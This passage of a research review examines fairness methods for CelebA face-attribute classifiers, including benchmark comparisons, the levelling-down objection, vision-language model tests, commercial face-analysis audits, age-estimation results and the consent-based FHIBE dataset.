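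*DDB* (2025), another diffusion method, addresses hair length and waviness as well as sex, since blond hair in CelebA is more often long and wavy. Its generated examples include blond people with short, straight hair. Luo and colleagues list its worst-subgroup accuracy as 85.8%, nearly the same as their own method's, but DDB uses group information.

None of these results exceeds group DRO's 88.9% on the standard task. Basu and colleagues came closest, with 88.8%, by training the whole network on a balanced set of real photographs as a final step. Generating images also takes a lot of computation. SAGE took about 152 hours of GPU time for CelebA, while retraining a last layer on real held-out images takes one quick fit. SAGE does have the advantage of needing no sex labels.

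### Inherited correlations and wrong labels

A generator can reproduce the bias it is supposed to correct, or add its own. *Gaussian Harmony* (2023) reports that a diffusion model trained on a balanced version of FairFace still produced a higher share of male faces than its training data. When trained on the complete dataset, the model produced too few people over 40. Prompts don't always prevent bias either. When Basu and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for waterbirds on land, more than half of the images contained water, even though "water" was listed as a term to avoid.

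Editing one attribute can also change others. When Ramaswamy and colleagues created balanced pairs for other targets, the ordinary classifier's score for "Attractive" changed by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. A dataset balanced for one target may therefore be unsuitable for another.

In the latent-space method, the biased classifier labels the generated images. If it misses most blond men, it will label many generated blond men "not blond", and the next classifier will learn to repeat the error. The latent-space boundary for blond hair was also worse for men, with an average precision of 19.8%, compared with 82.7% for women.

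Ramaswamy and colleagues reduce the problem by giving both images in a pair the label of the unedited one, which more often belongs to a well-represented subgroup. This works only if the edit preserves the target attribute. For arched eyebrows, which are rare in men, the classifier's score changed by 0.41 when the edit was meant to produce a man with arched eyebrows, but by only 0.09 when it was meant to produce a woman without them. Either the classifier failed to recognise the eyebrows on a man, or the edit removed them. Discarding pairs whose two images the classifier labelled differently didn't help, perhaps because this also discards correct images of people for whom the classifier is least accurate.

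Labels from people don't rely on the biased classifier, but they can still be wrong for the new images. CAT's labels are correct only if the edit works. g-SMOTE copies CelebA's labels, so one photo of a dark-haired man wrongly labelled blond can produce several more mislabelled images.

Automatic filtering catches some failures. Basu and colleagues used CLIP to keep the 75% of generated images that best matched both the target label and real images of the subgroup. This raised worst-subgroup accuracy to 84.1%, from 81.1% with random selection. A version of UTKFace had almost no girls, so they could compare the generated images there only with the text. The filter let through pictures of boys and pictures that looked nothing like the dataset. Accuracy on girls was 60.5%, lower than the 67.8% worst-subgroup accuracy with plain prompts.

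## Comparisons of methods under equal tuning

Most evidence for a fairness method comes from the paper that introduced it, and researchers have more reason to tune their own method than the baseline. Results are less favourable in side-by-side comparisons. On CelebA, many methods that narrow a gap between women and men also make the classifier less accurate for both, and changing the optimiser can change the gap as much as using a fairness method does.

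### Thirteen attributes and three baselines

Zietlow and colleagues tested seven existing methods and their own, g-SMOTE, on 13 CelebA attributes whose labels don't seem to depend on sex. They used existing code and compared each method with an ordinary network from the same setup. The table gives averages over the attributes, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points. "Higher" and "lower" refer to whichever sex has the higher or lower figure.

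| Method | Accuracy, higher | Accuracy, lower | True positive rate, higher | True positive rate, lower | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary, one network for all attributes** | 93.7 | 89.5 | 72.3 | 57.1 | 15.2 |
| Reweighting | 93.4 | 89.1 | 67.4 | 59.7 | 7.7 |
| One output per subgroup | 93.7 | 89.4 | 70.1 | 55.1 | 15.1 |
| Separate outputs for each sex | 93.0 | 88.9 | 75.6 | 66.1 | 9.6 |
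| Adversarial training | 93.2 | 88.1 | 59.6 | 40.7 | 18.9 |
| **Ordinary, one network per attribute** | 94.5 | 90.1 | 73.9 | 61.3 | 12.5 |
| Latent-space pairs | 94.0 | 89.9 | 70.4 | 61.3 | 9.1 |
| Penalty on the gap | 94.4 | 87.9 | 56.1 | 52.3 | 3.8 |
| Adaptive g-SMOTE | 94.4 | 90.4 | 74.1 | 59.8 | 14.3 |
| **Ordinary, smaller network, larger images** | 93.9 | 91.4 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 8.0 |
| Fair Mixup (blends images from the two groups) | 90.4 | 86.4 | 47.9 | 44.3 | 3.6 |

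All seven existing methods lowered accuracy for the worse-served sex, and six of them lowered it for the other sex too. The penalty and Fair Mixup had the smallest gaps, but they achieved them by missing far more people of both sexes. The penalty also widened the difference in accuracy between the sexes from 4.3 points to 6.6, because nearly all the lost accuracy was for the worse-served sex.

Separate outputs and reweighting look better if the aim is to find people who have the attribute. Separate outputs raised the true positive rate for both sexes, by nine points for the worse-served one. Reweighting raised the lower rate and reduced the higher one, which is the trade-off expected of fairness methods. Both methods lost accuracy because they produced more false positives. Adaptive g-SMOTE improved accuracy for the worse-served sex by 0.2 points, but its lower true positive rate fell by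 1.6 points and the gap widened. Zietlow and colleagues prefer accuracy because a classifier can raise its true positive rate just by predicting the attribute more often, but their own method, adaptive g-SMOTE, would rank below the baseline on true positive rate.

The comparison did not give every method the same tuning. The three baseline networks differ by up to 1.9 points in accuracy on the sex they classify less accurately, and only the penalty and Fair Mixup changed that accuracy by more. The third baseline, a ResNet-18 that takes images at twice the resolution, has a smaller gap between the sexes than most of the fairness methods applied to the other two. Someone who compared a new method at high resolution with an old baseline at low resolution could easily mistake the effect of the setup for the effect of the method.

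### The levelling-down objection

Philosophers have long used levelling down as an objection to the view that equality is good in itself. If it were, making the better-off worse off would be good in some way even when nobody gains. Zietlow and colleagues found a more extreme case than usual, in which the worse-served group also loses.

The objection is strongest where errors injure people. Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in one group and 70% in another, and a fairness penalty brings both rates to 65%. Among 1,000 patients with cancer in each group, the new program misses 250 more in the first group and 50 more in the second. Its equal-opportunity gap is zero, so it counts as perfectly fair by that measure, although it is worse for the patients the penalty was meant to help. Critics conclude that developers should aim to improve results for the worse-served group rather than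 equalise results between groups.

One of several replies is that equal error rates are something an institution owes the people it classifies, not a measure of how good the outcome is. On this view, an unequal program can wrong the second group even if replacing it with the worse program would be a mistake. Equality still matters morally, but the hospital should keep the first program.

A stronger reply is that lowering the better-served group's true positive rate can benefit the worse-served group when the two compete for limited places. If a classifier shortlists applicants for ten jobs, every qualified applicant it misses in one group leaves more room for the other, so it is wrong to say that nobody gains. This doesn't apply to cancer screening or to deciding whether hair is blond.

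Hardt and colleagues gave a third defence when they proposed equalized odds. The requirement shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. This incentive works for a lender, who loses money by turning away good borrowers. It is much weaker in the screening example, where the harm falls on the patients.

The objection therefore seems right for most uses of a face-attribute classifier, but it is a stronger argument against training for equal error rates than against measuring the gap between groups. A large gap is still a good reason to find out why one group gets worse results.

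### A benchmark in which no group may lose

Tan and colleagues built the objection into NH-Fair, a benchmark whose name is short for "no-harm fairness". Its rule is that a fairness method must leave every group at least as well served as a well-tuned ordinary classifier does. In terms of accuracy,

$$\mathrm{acc}_a(h) \ge \mathrm{acc}_a(h_{\text{ordinary}}) \quad \text{for every group } a$$

The benchmark covers 13 methods and seven datasets: CelebA, two other face collections (UTKFace and FairFace), Facet (photographs of people), two sets of skin-lesion images, and Waterbirds. All methods start from the same pre-trained ResNet-18. For each pairing of method and dataset, an automatic search tried 100 to 200 combinations of optimiser, learning rate, weight penalty and the method's own settings. The team then averaged five runs with the selected combination. The benchmark took over 10,000 hours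 on A100 GPUs. Tan and colleagues fault an earlier comparison, the Fair Fairness Benchmark, for covering mainly older methods and tuning them too little.

Equal tuning also requires a rule for choosing among the hundreds of trained networks. For ordinary training, the team finds the best accuracy $u_a$ that any candidate reached on each group, then picks the candidate closest to having all of them at once:

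$$\min_h \sqrt{\sum_a \big(u_a - \mathrm{acc}_a(h)\big)^2}$$

The rule then sorts a fairness method's candidates by how they compare with that baseline on validation images. If any candidate harms neither group, the rule picks the one with the smallest accuracy gap. Otherwise, it picks one that helps the worse-served group but harms the other. If there are none of those either, it picks the candidate closest to the baseline from those that harm both groups.

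The selected networks often broke the no-harm rule on test images. One method can't handle FairFace's seven classes, which leaves 90 pairings:

| Result compared with ordinary training | Pairings |
|---|---|
| Neither group worse off | 29 |
| Worse-served group gained, better-served group lost | 9 |
| Both groups lost | 39 |
| Better-served group gained, worse-served group lost | 13 |

For the skin-lesion images, the comparison uses AUC instead of accuracy. Many of the losses are small, and some are surely due to chance. But harm to both groups was still the most common outcome after careful tuning, so poor tuning can't fully explain the levelling down that Zietlow and colleagues found.

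For some methods, meeting the rule on the validation set also did not reliably predict meeting it on the test set. Last-layer retraining met the rule on the validation sets of all seven datasets but on the test sets of only two. The method normally fits its new layer to validation images, which would inflate its validation results.

### Wavy hair

The CelebA task in NH-Fair is to predict wavy hair, with women and men as the groups. Ordinary training reached 86.57% accuracy, with a gap of 6.76 points between the groups. The paper gives the lower group accuracy without naming the group, but it must be women's, because women make up 58% of the images and the two group accuracies combine to give the overall figure only if women's is lower.

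That is a misleading guide to who is badly served. About 44% of women and 15% of men in CelebA have the label, so a classifier can do well on men by mostly saying no. The published scores are enough to estimate what happens to the people with wavy hair. With $\pi_a$ again standing for the share of group $a$ that has the label, accuracy is

$$\mathrm{acc}_a = \pi_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)(1-\mathrm{FPR}_a)$$

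and the earlier formula for the share of "yes" answers uses the same two rates.

The two accuracies, the demographic parity score and the equalized-odds score give four equations for the four unknown rates. The last two columns below show the resulting estimates. Higher equalized-odds scores indicate greater fairness.

| Method | Women, accuracy | Men, accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Equalized-odds score | Wavy-haired women found | Wavy-haired men found |
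|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.76 | 81.9 | 81% | 55% |
| Random augmentation | 83.9% | 90.7% | 6.80 | 81.7 | 80% | 54% |
| Last-layer retraining | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.74 | 81.8 | 81% | 55% |
| Group DRO | 83.5% | 89.8% | 6.31 | 78.7 | 80% | 48% |
| FSCL (contrastive) | 82.6% | 89.9% | 7.35 | 85.5 | 79% | 59% |
| GapReg (penalty on a chosen gap) | 83.2% | 89.1% | 5.90 | 93.9 | 76% | 68% |
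| MCDP (penalty on differences in scores) | 77.1% | 84.7% | 7.52 | 89.6 | 56% | 69% |

GapReg has the smallest accuracy gap, but it counts as levelling down under the no-harm rule because accuracy fell for both sexes, to 85.62% overall. It also seems to have correctly identified about 13 percentage points more of the wavy-haired men, the subgroup on which ordinary training did worst, so it would rank near the top by worst-subgroup accuracy. The no-harm rule doesn't reflect that gain because it compares women and men as whole groups, and extra false positives among the many men without wavy hair outweigh the gain.

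This result contrasts with the one for wide networks classifying blond hair, where penalties had little effect. One possible explanation is that the search could choose a penalty on demographic parity, which stays active even when a network fits its training labels. Training also stopped once validation results levelled off, which may have left enough errors for the other penalties to have an effect. Results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points for GapReg's equalized-odds score.

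MCDP brought the rates of "yes" answers for women and men too close together. Its demographic parity score is 93, whereas a perfect classifier would score about 70 because wavy hair is more common among women in CelebA. The networks apparently reached this score by missing nearly half of the wavy-haired women.

Group DRO and last-layer retraining do much worse on wavy hair than on blond hair, probably more because of how the groups were defined than because of tuning. For blond hair, researchers gave both methods the four subgroups. For wavy hair, Tan and colleagues describe balancing the images used for last-layer retraining across the sensitive groups, which are just women and men, so wavy hair stays as closely tied to sex as before. If their group DRO also used only these two groups, it would have given more weight to women, who had the higher loss, and less to wavy-haired men. That would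 explain why it seems to have identified fewer wavy-haired men than ordinary training did.

### What random augmentation improves

RandAugment was the clearest winner in NH-Fair, as the only method that did not leave either group worse off on any of the seven test sets. It applies random changes such as rotations to the training images and needs no group labels. The team left out colour changes because they could alter skin tone. Tan and colleagues recommend trying augmentation before any specialised fairness method.

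The evidence in favor of augmentation comes from datasets other than CelebA. On CelebA, augmentation raised accuracy by 0.13 points for women and 0.17 for men, less than the variation between runs, and left the gap essentially unchanged. The group with worse results gained 1.8 points on one of the skin datasets and 1.4 on FairFace.

Even there, augmentation mostly improves accuracy rather than equality. The accuracy gap widened slightly on five of the seven datasets and narrowed on two, Facet and one skin dataset. The paper's abstract reports consistent "parity gains" from augmentation, which the accuracy gaps don't support. The practical advice still holds, though, because a method that improves results for everyone avoids the levelling-down objection.

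Augmentation had a larger effect on CelebA in the earlier comparison by Zietlow and colleagues, who measured a worst-group accuracy of 89.15% with no augmentation, 89.78% with random mirror images and 90.17% with RandAugment. NH-Fair's ordinary networks already train on mirrored images, so its baseline includes part of this benefit. In the main comparison by Zietlow and colleagues, the ordinary networks used RandAugment as well, which made them harder to beat.

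Tan and colleagues also combined augmentation with three fairness methods. With group DRO on UTKFace, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 92.9% and the gap fell from 2.4 points to 1.6. The same combination lowered accuracy on one of the skin datasets, so the gains from the two methods aren't simply additive.

### Choices that change the ranking

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, moved CelebA's gap more than GapReg did. With ordinary training and everything else tuned as before, the results were:

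| Optimiser | Accuracy | Women, accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 86.57% | 83.76% | 6.76 |
| Adagrad | 86.65% | 83.62% | 7.33 |
| AdamW | 86.48% | 83.30% | 7.67 |
| Adam | 86.11% | 82.85% | 7.89 |

GapReg narrowed the gap by 0.86 points from the SGD baseline, while switching from Adam to SGD narrowed it by 1.13. Comparing a method trained with SGD to a baseline trained with Adam could therefore show an improvement even if the method contributed nothing. Using one optimiser throughout doesn't solve this, because the best choice depends on the dataset. On one of the skin datasets, AdamW beat SGD by 1.6 points of AUC and had a smaller gap.

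Batch size and network depth mattered less on CelebA. The gap stayed between 6.7 and 7.0 points across batches of 32 to 1,024 images, and between 6.8 and 7.2 points across networks of 18 to 101 layers. Tan and colleagues therefore advise concentrating tuning on the optimiser and learning rate. Depth mattered more on Waterbirds, where going from 18 to 50 layers raised accuracy from 85.6% to 90.3% and the equalized-odds score from 67 to 81.

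The rule for selecting a network can reverse a ranking. The team compared its own rules with simply picking the most accurate network. For ordinary training on CelebA this changed the gap by only 0.14 points. On HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion images with younger and older patients as the groups, it changed which method looked better:

| Selection rule | Ordinary, AUC | Group DRO, AUC | Ordinary, worst-group AUC | Group DRO, worst-group AUC |
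|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest overall score | 88.3 | 89.0 | 83.6 | 85.2 |
| NH-Fair's rules | 88.4 | 87.7 | 84.7 | 84.0 |

The differences are within the variation between runs, so neither ranking is secure. They do suggest a bias in the benchmark that makes it harder for fairness methods to match the baseline's test accuracy. NH-Fair picks the baseline network by how close it comes to the best accuracy on each group, but it can pick a fairness method's network for a small gap between groups even when a more accurate one is available.

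Model selection matters far more when the score is worst-subgroup accuracy, as the comparison by Idrissi and colleagues showed. Accuracy on women or men as a whole depends mainly on common cases, which most well-trained networks handle about equally well.

The choice of attribute can also make a method look more effective than it is on average. Zietlow and colleagues list results for 32 attributes after training on 10,000 images. Adaptive g-SMOTE raised worst-group accuracy by an average of 0.25 points. Its largest gain was 0.91 points for wavy hair, almost four times the average. For big lips, it lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.19 points.

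Wavy hair is also a doubtful choice for NH-Fair. Ramaswamy and colleagues list it among the attributes that CelebA's labellers marked inconsistently, so a one-point difference between two methods may partly reflect how well each network reproduces the labellers' habits. Tan and colleagues looked for protected attributes with a clear disparity, which doesn't ensure that the labels are reliable.

Methods that improve fairness on Waterbirds often don't improve it on images of people. Last-layer retraining raised the equalized-odds score on Waterbirds from 67 to 98, and resampling raised it from 67 to 91, but neither changed the score on CelebA. Tan and colleagues conclude that artificial links between birds and backgrounds may be easier to correct for than real differences between groups of people, and they advise against relying on datasets like Waterbirds to judge fairness.

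### Vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer a question about a photograph without training on CelebA's labels, so it cannot learn the dataset's link between sex and hair from those labels. Tan and colleagues tested two types of these models. CLIP and BLIP-2 choose between two captions, one for wavy hair and one for non-wavy hair, by picking the one whose features are more similar to the image's. The larger chat models received the photograph with a yes/no question.

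The results are for an older generation of models, from 2025 or earlier. The team can't rule out that the models' training data included CelebA's photographs. The table also includes a program that always answers "no", whose figures follow from the label frequencies.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Women, accuracy | Men, accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Equalized-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
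| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 86.6% | 83.8% | 90.5% | 6.76 | 81.9 |
| Always "no" | 68% | 56% | 85% | 30 | 100 |
| CLIP | 74.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 15.97 | 83.7 |
| BLIP-2 | 47.4% | 54.9% | 36.8% | 18.09 | 97.2 |
| LLaVA-1.6 34B | 44.8% | 53.4% | 32.7% | 20.75 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 68.8% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 4.70 | 92.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.0% | 72.2% | 76.7% | 4.47 | 92.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 83.7% | 80.5% | 88.2% | 7.62 | 84.8 |

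Gemma 3 27B has the smallest gap, but it is less accurate than the small trained network by about 12 points for women and 14 for men. Qwen's largest model is barely more accurate than always answering "no". LLaVA-1.6 34B has an excellent equalized-odds score because it answers "yes" for about 86% of the photographs and hardly distinguishes wavy hair from any other, so it treats the sexes alike. Llama 4 Scout comes closest to the trained network, with slightly lower accuracy and a slightly larger gap.

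The labels may explain some of the shortfall. The trained network had about 160,000 examples of how CelebA's labellers applied the term "wavy hair", while a chat model had to rely on its ordinary meaning. On UTKFace, where the task was to classify people as male or female and the groups were white and non-white people, Gemma 3 27B reached 97.3% accuracy with a gap of 0.9 points, compared with 92.8% and 2.3 points for the trained network.

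Larger models were not reliably fairer. Each cell in the next table lists values from the smallest model to the largest, with sizes in billions of parameters. The Llama row combines two Llama 3.2 models with Llama 4 Scout.

| Family | Sizes | Accuracy on wavy hair | Accuracy gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | 7, 13, 34 | 50%, 47%, 45% | 5.9, 13.0, 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7, 32, 72 | 65%, 43%, 69% | 2.8, 25.3, 4.7 |
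| Gemma 3 | 4, 12, 27 | 45%, 66%, 74% | 13.6, 1.8, 4.5 |
| Llama | 11, 90, 109 | 82%, 76%, 84% | 9.6, 17.9, 7.6 |

Across five datasets, accuracy mostly rose with model size, while the gap showed no steady trend. Tan and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than size. The wavy-hair figures don't clearly support that, because the gap varies by more than 20 points within the Qwen family.

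The wording of the question may account for some of these swings. Tan and colleagues tried two other wordings on four of the models and describe the results as broadly consistent, with a few exceptions. Gemma 3 12B is a large exception. Its gap was 1.8 points when the question was whether the person is wavy-haired, and 23.6 points when the instruction was to classify the hair texture as wavy or non-wavy. The published scores imply that it correctly identified over 90% of the wavy-haired people with the first wording and fewer than half with the second. The change in wording seems to have affected how readily the model labels hair as wavy. A gap measured with a single prompt is therefore weak evidence of how fair a chat model is.

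When asked for an open-ended description of the ethnic background of people in FairFace, the two Llama 3.2 models refused for 81% and 95% of the photographs, which left too few answers to compare accuracy between women and men.

### Removing sex from CLIP's features

The benchmark includes two methods meant to make CLIP fairer without retraining it. FairerCLIP transforms the image and caption features to make them as statistically independent of sex as possible. SFID looks for individual features that carry information about sex and replaces their values. Both were tuned on the validation images.

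| | Accuracy | Women, accuracy | Men, accuracy | Accuracy gap, in points | Equalized-odds score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 15.97 | 83.7 |
| FairerCLIP | 73.8% | 67.3% | 82.9% | 15.56 | 83.8 |
| SFID | 72.1% | 66.4% | 80.1% | 13.69 | 95.7 |

FairerCLIP made no difference beyond the variation between runs. SFID narrowed the accuracy gap between the sexes by two points, but both lost accuracy, so it fails the no-harm rule. Its equalized-odds score was much better because CLIP found more of the wavy-haired men, though it also found fewer of the wavy-haired women. By the same calculation as before, the share found rose from about 17% to roughly 29% for men and fell from about 42% to roughly 35% for women, so CLIP still missed most people with wavy hair.

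## Audits of deployed face analysis and datasets built with consent

Researchers train their CelebA classifiers themselves, so they know which images and labels went into them. Companies that sell face analysis often keep this information secret, so outsiders can only test the finished product on their own photographs. The best-known of these tests covered gender and age rather than blond hair or smiles. Most CelebA studies use gender to define the groups.

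### Gender Shades

For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in 2017. Existing benchmarks contained too few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one published by the US government. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments have many women. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's Fitzpatrick skin type, and types IV to VI counted as darker. Balakrishnan and colleagues later used the same portraits.

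The table shows the share of each group that the software misclassified.

| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

(The paper defines its error rate as the share of wrong answers among faces given a particular label. Its numbers add up only if they are shares of each group, as in the table, so two rows of the original seem to be swapped.)

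The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which could have caused some of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa separately, because its portraits were of consistent quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women there and no one else. This result makes image quality an unlikely explanation, although the South African set has only about 27 lighter-skinned women. The result doesn't establish that skin colour caused the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru point out that darker skin may go along with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data. The later experiment with matched faces also pointed to hair length rather than skin tone.

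All three companies released new versions within months. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and reported in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) that errors on darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31% and 23% of the same women. Publicity probably explains part of the difference, but the three companies had also learned from the first audit what kind of portrait to test on.

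### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU's rules

In June 2022, Microsoft closed its tools for inferring emotion, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and make-up to new customers, and gave existing customers a year to stop using them. CelebA has labels for all of these except emotion. Microsoft continued to offer detection of glasses and blur, which are also CelebA attributes. It also kept the withdrawn predictions for Seeing AI, a tool that tells people with visual impairments what is around them (Fortune, 2022).

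Microsoft's main reason was the risk of misuse, such as stereotyping people or unfairly denying them a service. Equal error rates would not remove that risk, because even a gender classifier that makes no errors can be used to deny women a service.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, bans systems that use biometric data, such as face images, to infer an individual's race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban has applied since February 2025. Its list does not include sex, age or hair colour, although the Act's preamble mentions all three as examples of biometric categories. The Act also lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as race, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias.

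### Age checks

Age estimation is still a growing business. NIST, the US standards institute, says that shops and websites might use it to control alcohol sales and access to adult content, and that recent laws on age checks have made it more important. Burt (2026) reports in *ROC expands into developer market with debut of facial age estimation SaaS* that the company ROC began selling it to developers as an online service in October 2026.

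NIST tests age estimation software on large sets of government photographs. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) describe a rule called Challenge 25, for products with a legal purchase age of 18. A customer whose estimated age is 25 or older passes, and anyone with a lower estimate has to prove their age in another way. A minor who passes counts as a false positive.

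In the August 2025 update, 30 of the 33 algorithms had a higher false positive rate for girls aged 14 to 17 than for boys. The boys and girls in the sample may differ in age, and 17-year-olds pass far more often than 14-year-olds, so the next table includes only 17-year-olds. It gives the percentage who passed as 25 or older, by region of birth, which NIST uses as a proxy for ethnicity.

| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, Eastern Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, Eastern Europe |
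|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regula 000 | 7 | 1.3 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17 | 1.4 | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Yoti 003 | 11 | 12 | 5 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Dermalog 002 | 11 | 29 | 31 | 7 | 5.4 | 6 |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39 | 24 | 12 | 76 | 36 | 6 |

The group with the worst results varies by product, so a buyer can't infer one product's gaps from another's. Girls born in East Africa pass most often with Regula and Innovatrics, girls born in Eastern Europe with Dermalog, and boys born in East Africa with Neurotechnology.

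Raising the threshold narrows the gap between girls and boys while protecting both groups better. With Regula's algorithm, raising it from 25 to 28 lowers the false positive rate from 1.2% to 0.3% for girls aged 14 to 17 and from 0.3% to 0.1% for boys. But the share of adults who have to prove their age rises from 12.6% to 19.0%.

In May 2026, average errors and demographic disparities were both falling among the latest algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. One new algorithm, from Entrust, wrongly held up 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men. If an algorithm tends to overestimate women's ages, it will hold up fewer adult women but let more underage girls pass, so the two kinds of error need to be reported separately. *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) adds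 that rankings change with the threshold, the demographic group and the image resolution. Demographic disparities also persist in face verification, which checks whether two photographs show the same person, according to Singal's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026).

### FHIBE

Sony AI built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) to test software on photographs whose subjects had agreed to this use, and published it in *Nature* in November 2025. The table compares FHIBE with CelebA, using the description in the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025).

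| | CelebA | FHIBE |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 202,599 | 10,318 |
| People | 10,177 celebrities | 1,981 paid participants |
| Source of the photographs | The internet | The participants |
| Gender | "Male" label, judged by labellers | Self-reported pronouns |
| Ancestry | No label | Self-reported |
| Skin colour | "Pale Skin" label, judged by labellers | Self-reported, natural and as it appears |
| Hair colour | Judged by labellers | Self-reported, natural and as it appears |
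| Permitted use | Non-commercial research | Testing, including commercial, and training of bias-reduction tools |

Four data companies recruited the participants for FHIBE, who had to be adults, pass a short English test and sign a consent form. The photographs come from 81 jurisdictions, according to Sony AI's *What is FHIBE?*, and most participants supplied about six. They also reported the lighting, weather and setting, so a tester can check whether a gap between groups comes from the people or from the conditions in the photographs. Other workers outlined faces and bodies, and quality checkers could give a different answer for visible features such as hair colour. Nobody could check pronouns or ancestry from the photographs, so the dataset uses the participants' own answers.

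Participants in Sony AI's dataset can withdraw at any time. The company then replaces their images, releases a new version and tells users to delete the old one. This gives participants control that the celebrities in CelebA never had, but researchers can no longer rerun an old test on exactly the same images.

Sony AI's *Introducing FHIBE* (2025) reports that tests with the dataset found models that misgendered people because of their hairstyles, associated African ancestry with rural settings and produced toxic text in response to some prompts about gender. The hairstyle finding is consistent with the CelebA experiments in which changing hair length changed a classifier's answer. The announcement gives examples but no rates, so it doesn't establish how common these failures are. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2025), a press summary in Japanese, says the team compared FHIBE with 27 existing datasets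 and found it stronger on diversity and consent.

FHIBE's designers aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry, but younger people and those of African or Asian ancestry are overrepresented, while older people and those with lighter skin are underrepresented. The groups are also small, with an average of 40 people and 206 images. An accuracy of 50% measured on 206 independent images would have a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. Images of the same person are not independent, so the actual standard error is between 3.5 points and the 7.9 points expected for 40 independent images.

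The terms of use also prevent some of the most obvious audits, because they forbid users from predicting participants' gender or race, or using the images to evaluate tools for biometric categorisation. Self-reported pronouns would make FHIBE a better test set for *Gender Shades* than portraits labelled from names and appearance, but the terms appear to rule out repeating that study. It is less clear whether they allow testing a blond-hair classifier, since hair colour is visible but may count as a biometric category.

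Collecting images with consent is also expensive. The images cost about $308,500, or $30 each, and quality checks, legal work and the data platform added about $450,000. These figures leave out the work of 25 staff. At $30 per image, a collection as large as CelebA would cost about $6 million before those additional expenses.

### Whether fairness carries over to other photographs

A classifier that treats groups equally on one set of faces may not do so on another. *FineFACE* (Manzoor and Rattani, 2024) tested this with a gender classifier trained on FairFace, a collection of 108,000 faces labelled by race. Its method, which needs no group labels, adds classifiers to the middle layers of a ResNet-50 so that the final prediction uses fine details such as edges as well as larger structures. Each classifier also marks the image region it relied on, and the others train on that region.

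The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy over the groups, which are combinations of race and sex except on CelebA.

| Test images | Ordinary ResNet-50 | FineFACE |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 82.4% to 98.1% | 95.1% to 97.2% |
| LFWA+ | 78.3% to 98.7% | 94.8% to 100% |
| UTKFace | 65.7% to 95.1% | 79.7% to 95.1% |
| CelebA, women and men only | 90.6% to 94.9% | 96.4% to 99.0% |

FineFACE narrowed the range of accuracy across groups on every test set compared with ordinary training, but its near-equality on FairFace did not extend to UTKFace. On FairFace, accuracy was 97.2% for Black men and 96.2% for Black women. On UTKFace, it was 93.9% for Black men and 79.7% for Black women. Manzoor and Rattani attribute the weaker UTKFace results to poor-quality pictures.

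Even the direction of a gap can differ between datasets. For every race in FairFace, the ordinary network was less accurate on women than on men, but on CelebA it was less accurate on men. An audit on CelebA alone would therefore have been wrong about which sex had lower accuracy on FairFace.

Manzoor and Rattani also trained FineFACE on 13 CelebA attributes, including blond hair, and report an average equal-opportunity gap of 1.2 points, compared with 12.5 for ordinary training. They did not test these classifiers on other datasets, and the CelebA figures are puzzling. Averaged over the attributes, accuracy was 92.94% for the better-served sex and 92.76% for the other, so the differences on all 13 attributes add up to only 2.3 points. For blond hair, the lower accuracy was 94.4%, so accuracy on men was at most 96.8%. A program that never labels a man blond would be right on 97.7% of the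 men in CelebA's test set. FineFACE would therefore have to be less accurate than that program on men's hair, and also almost equally accurate for both sexes on the other 12 attributes. This is possible but unlikely, so the result needs replication.

The baseline is also a problem because it probably had a different setup from FineFACE, as its figures match those published by Zietlow and colleagues. FineFACE used 448 by 448 pixel images, and the earlier comparison had found a smaller gap in an ordinary network that used larger images.

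### Celebrities and customers

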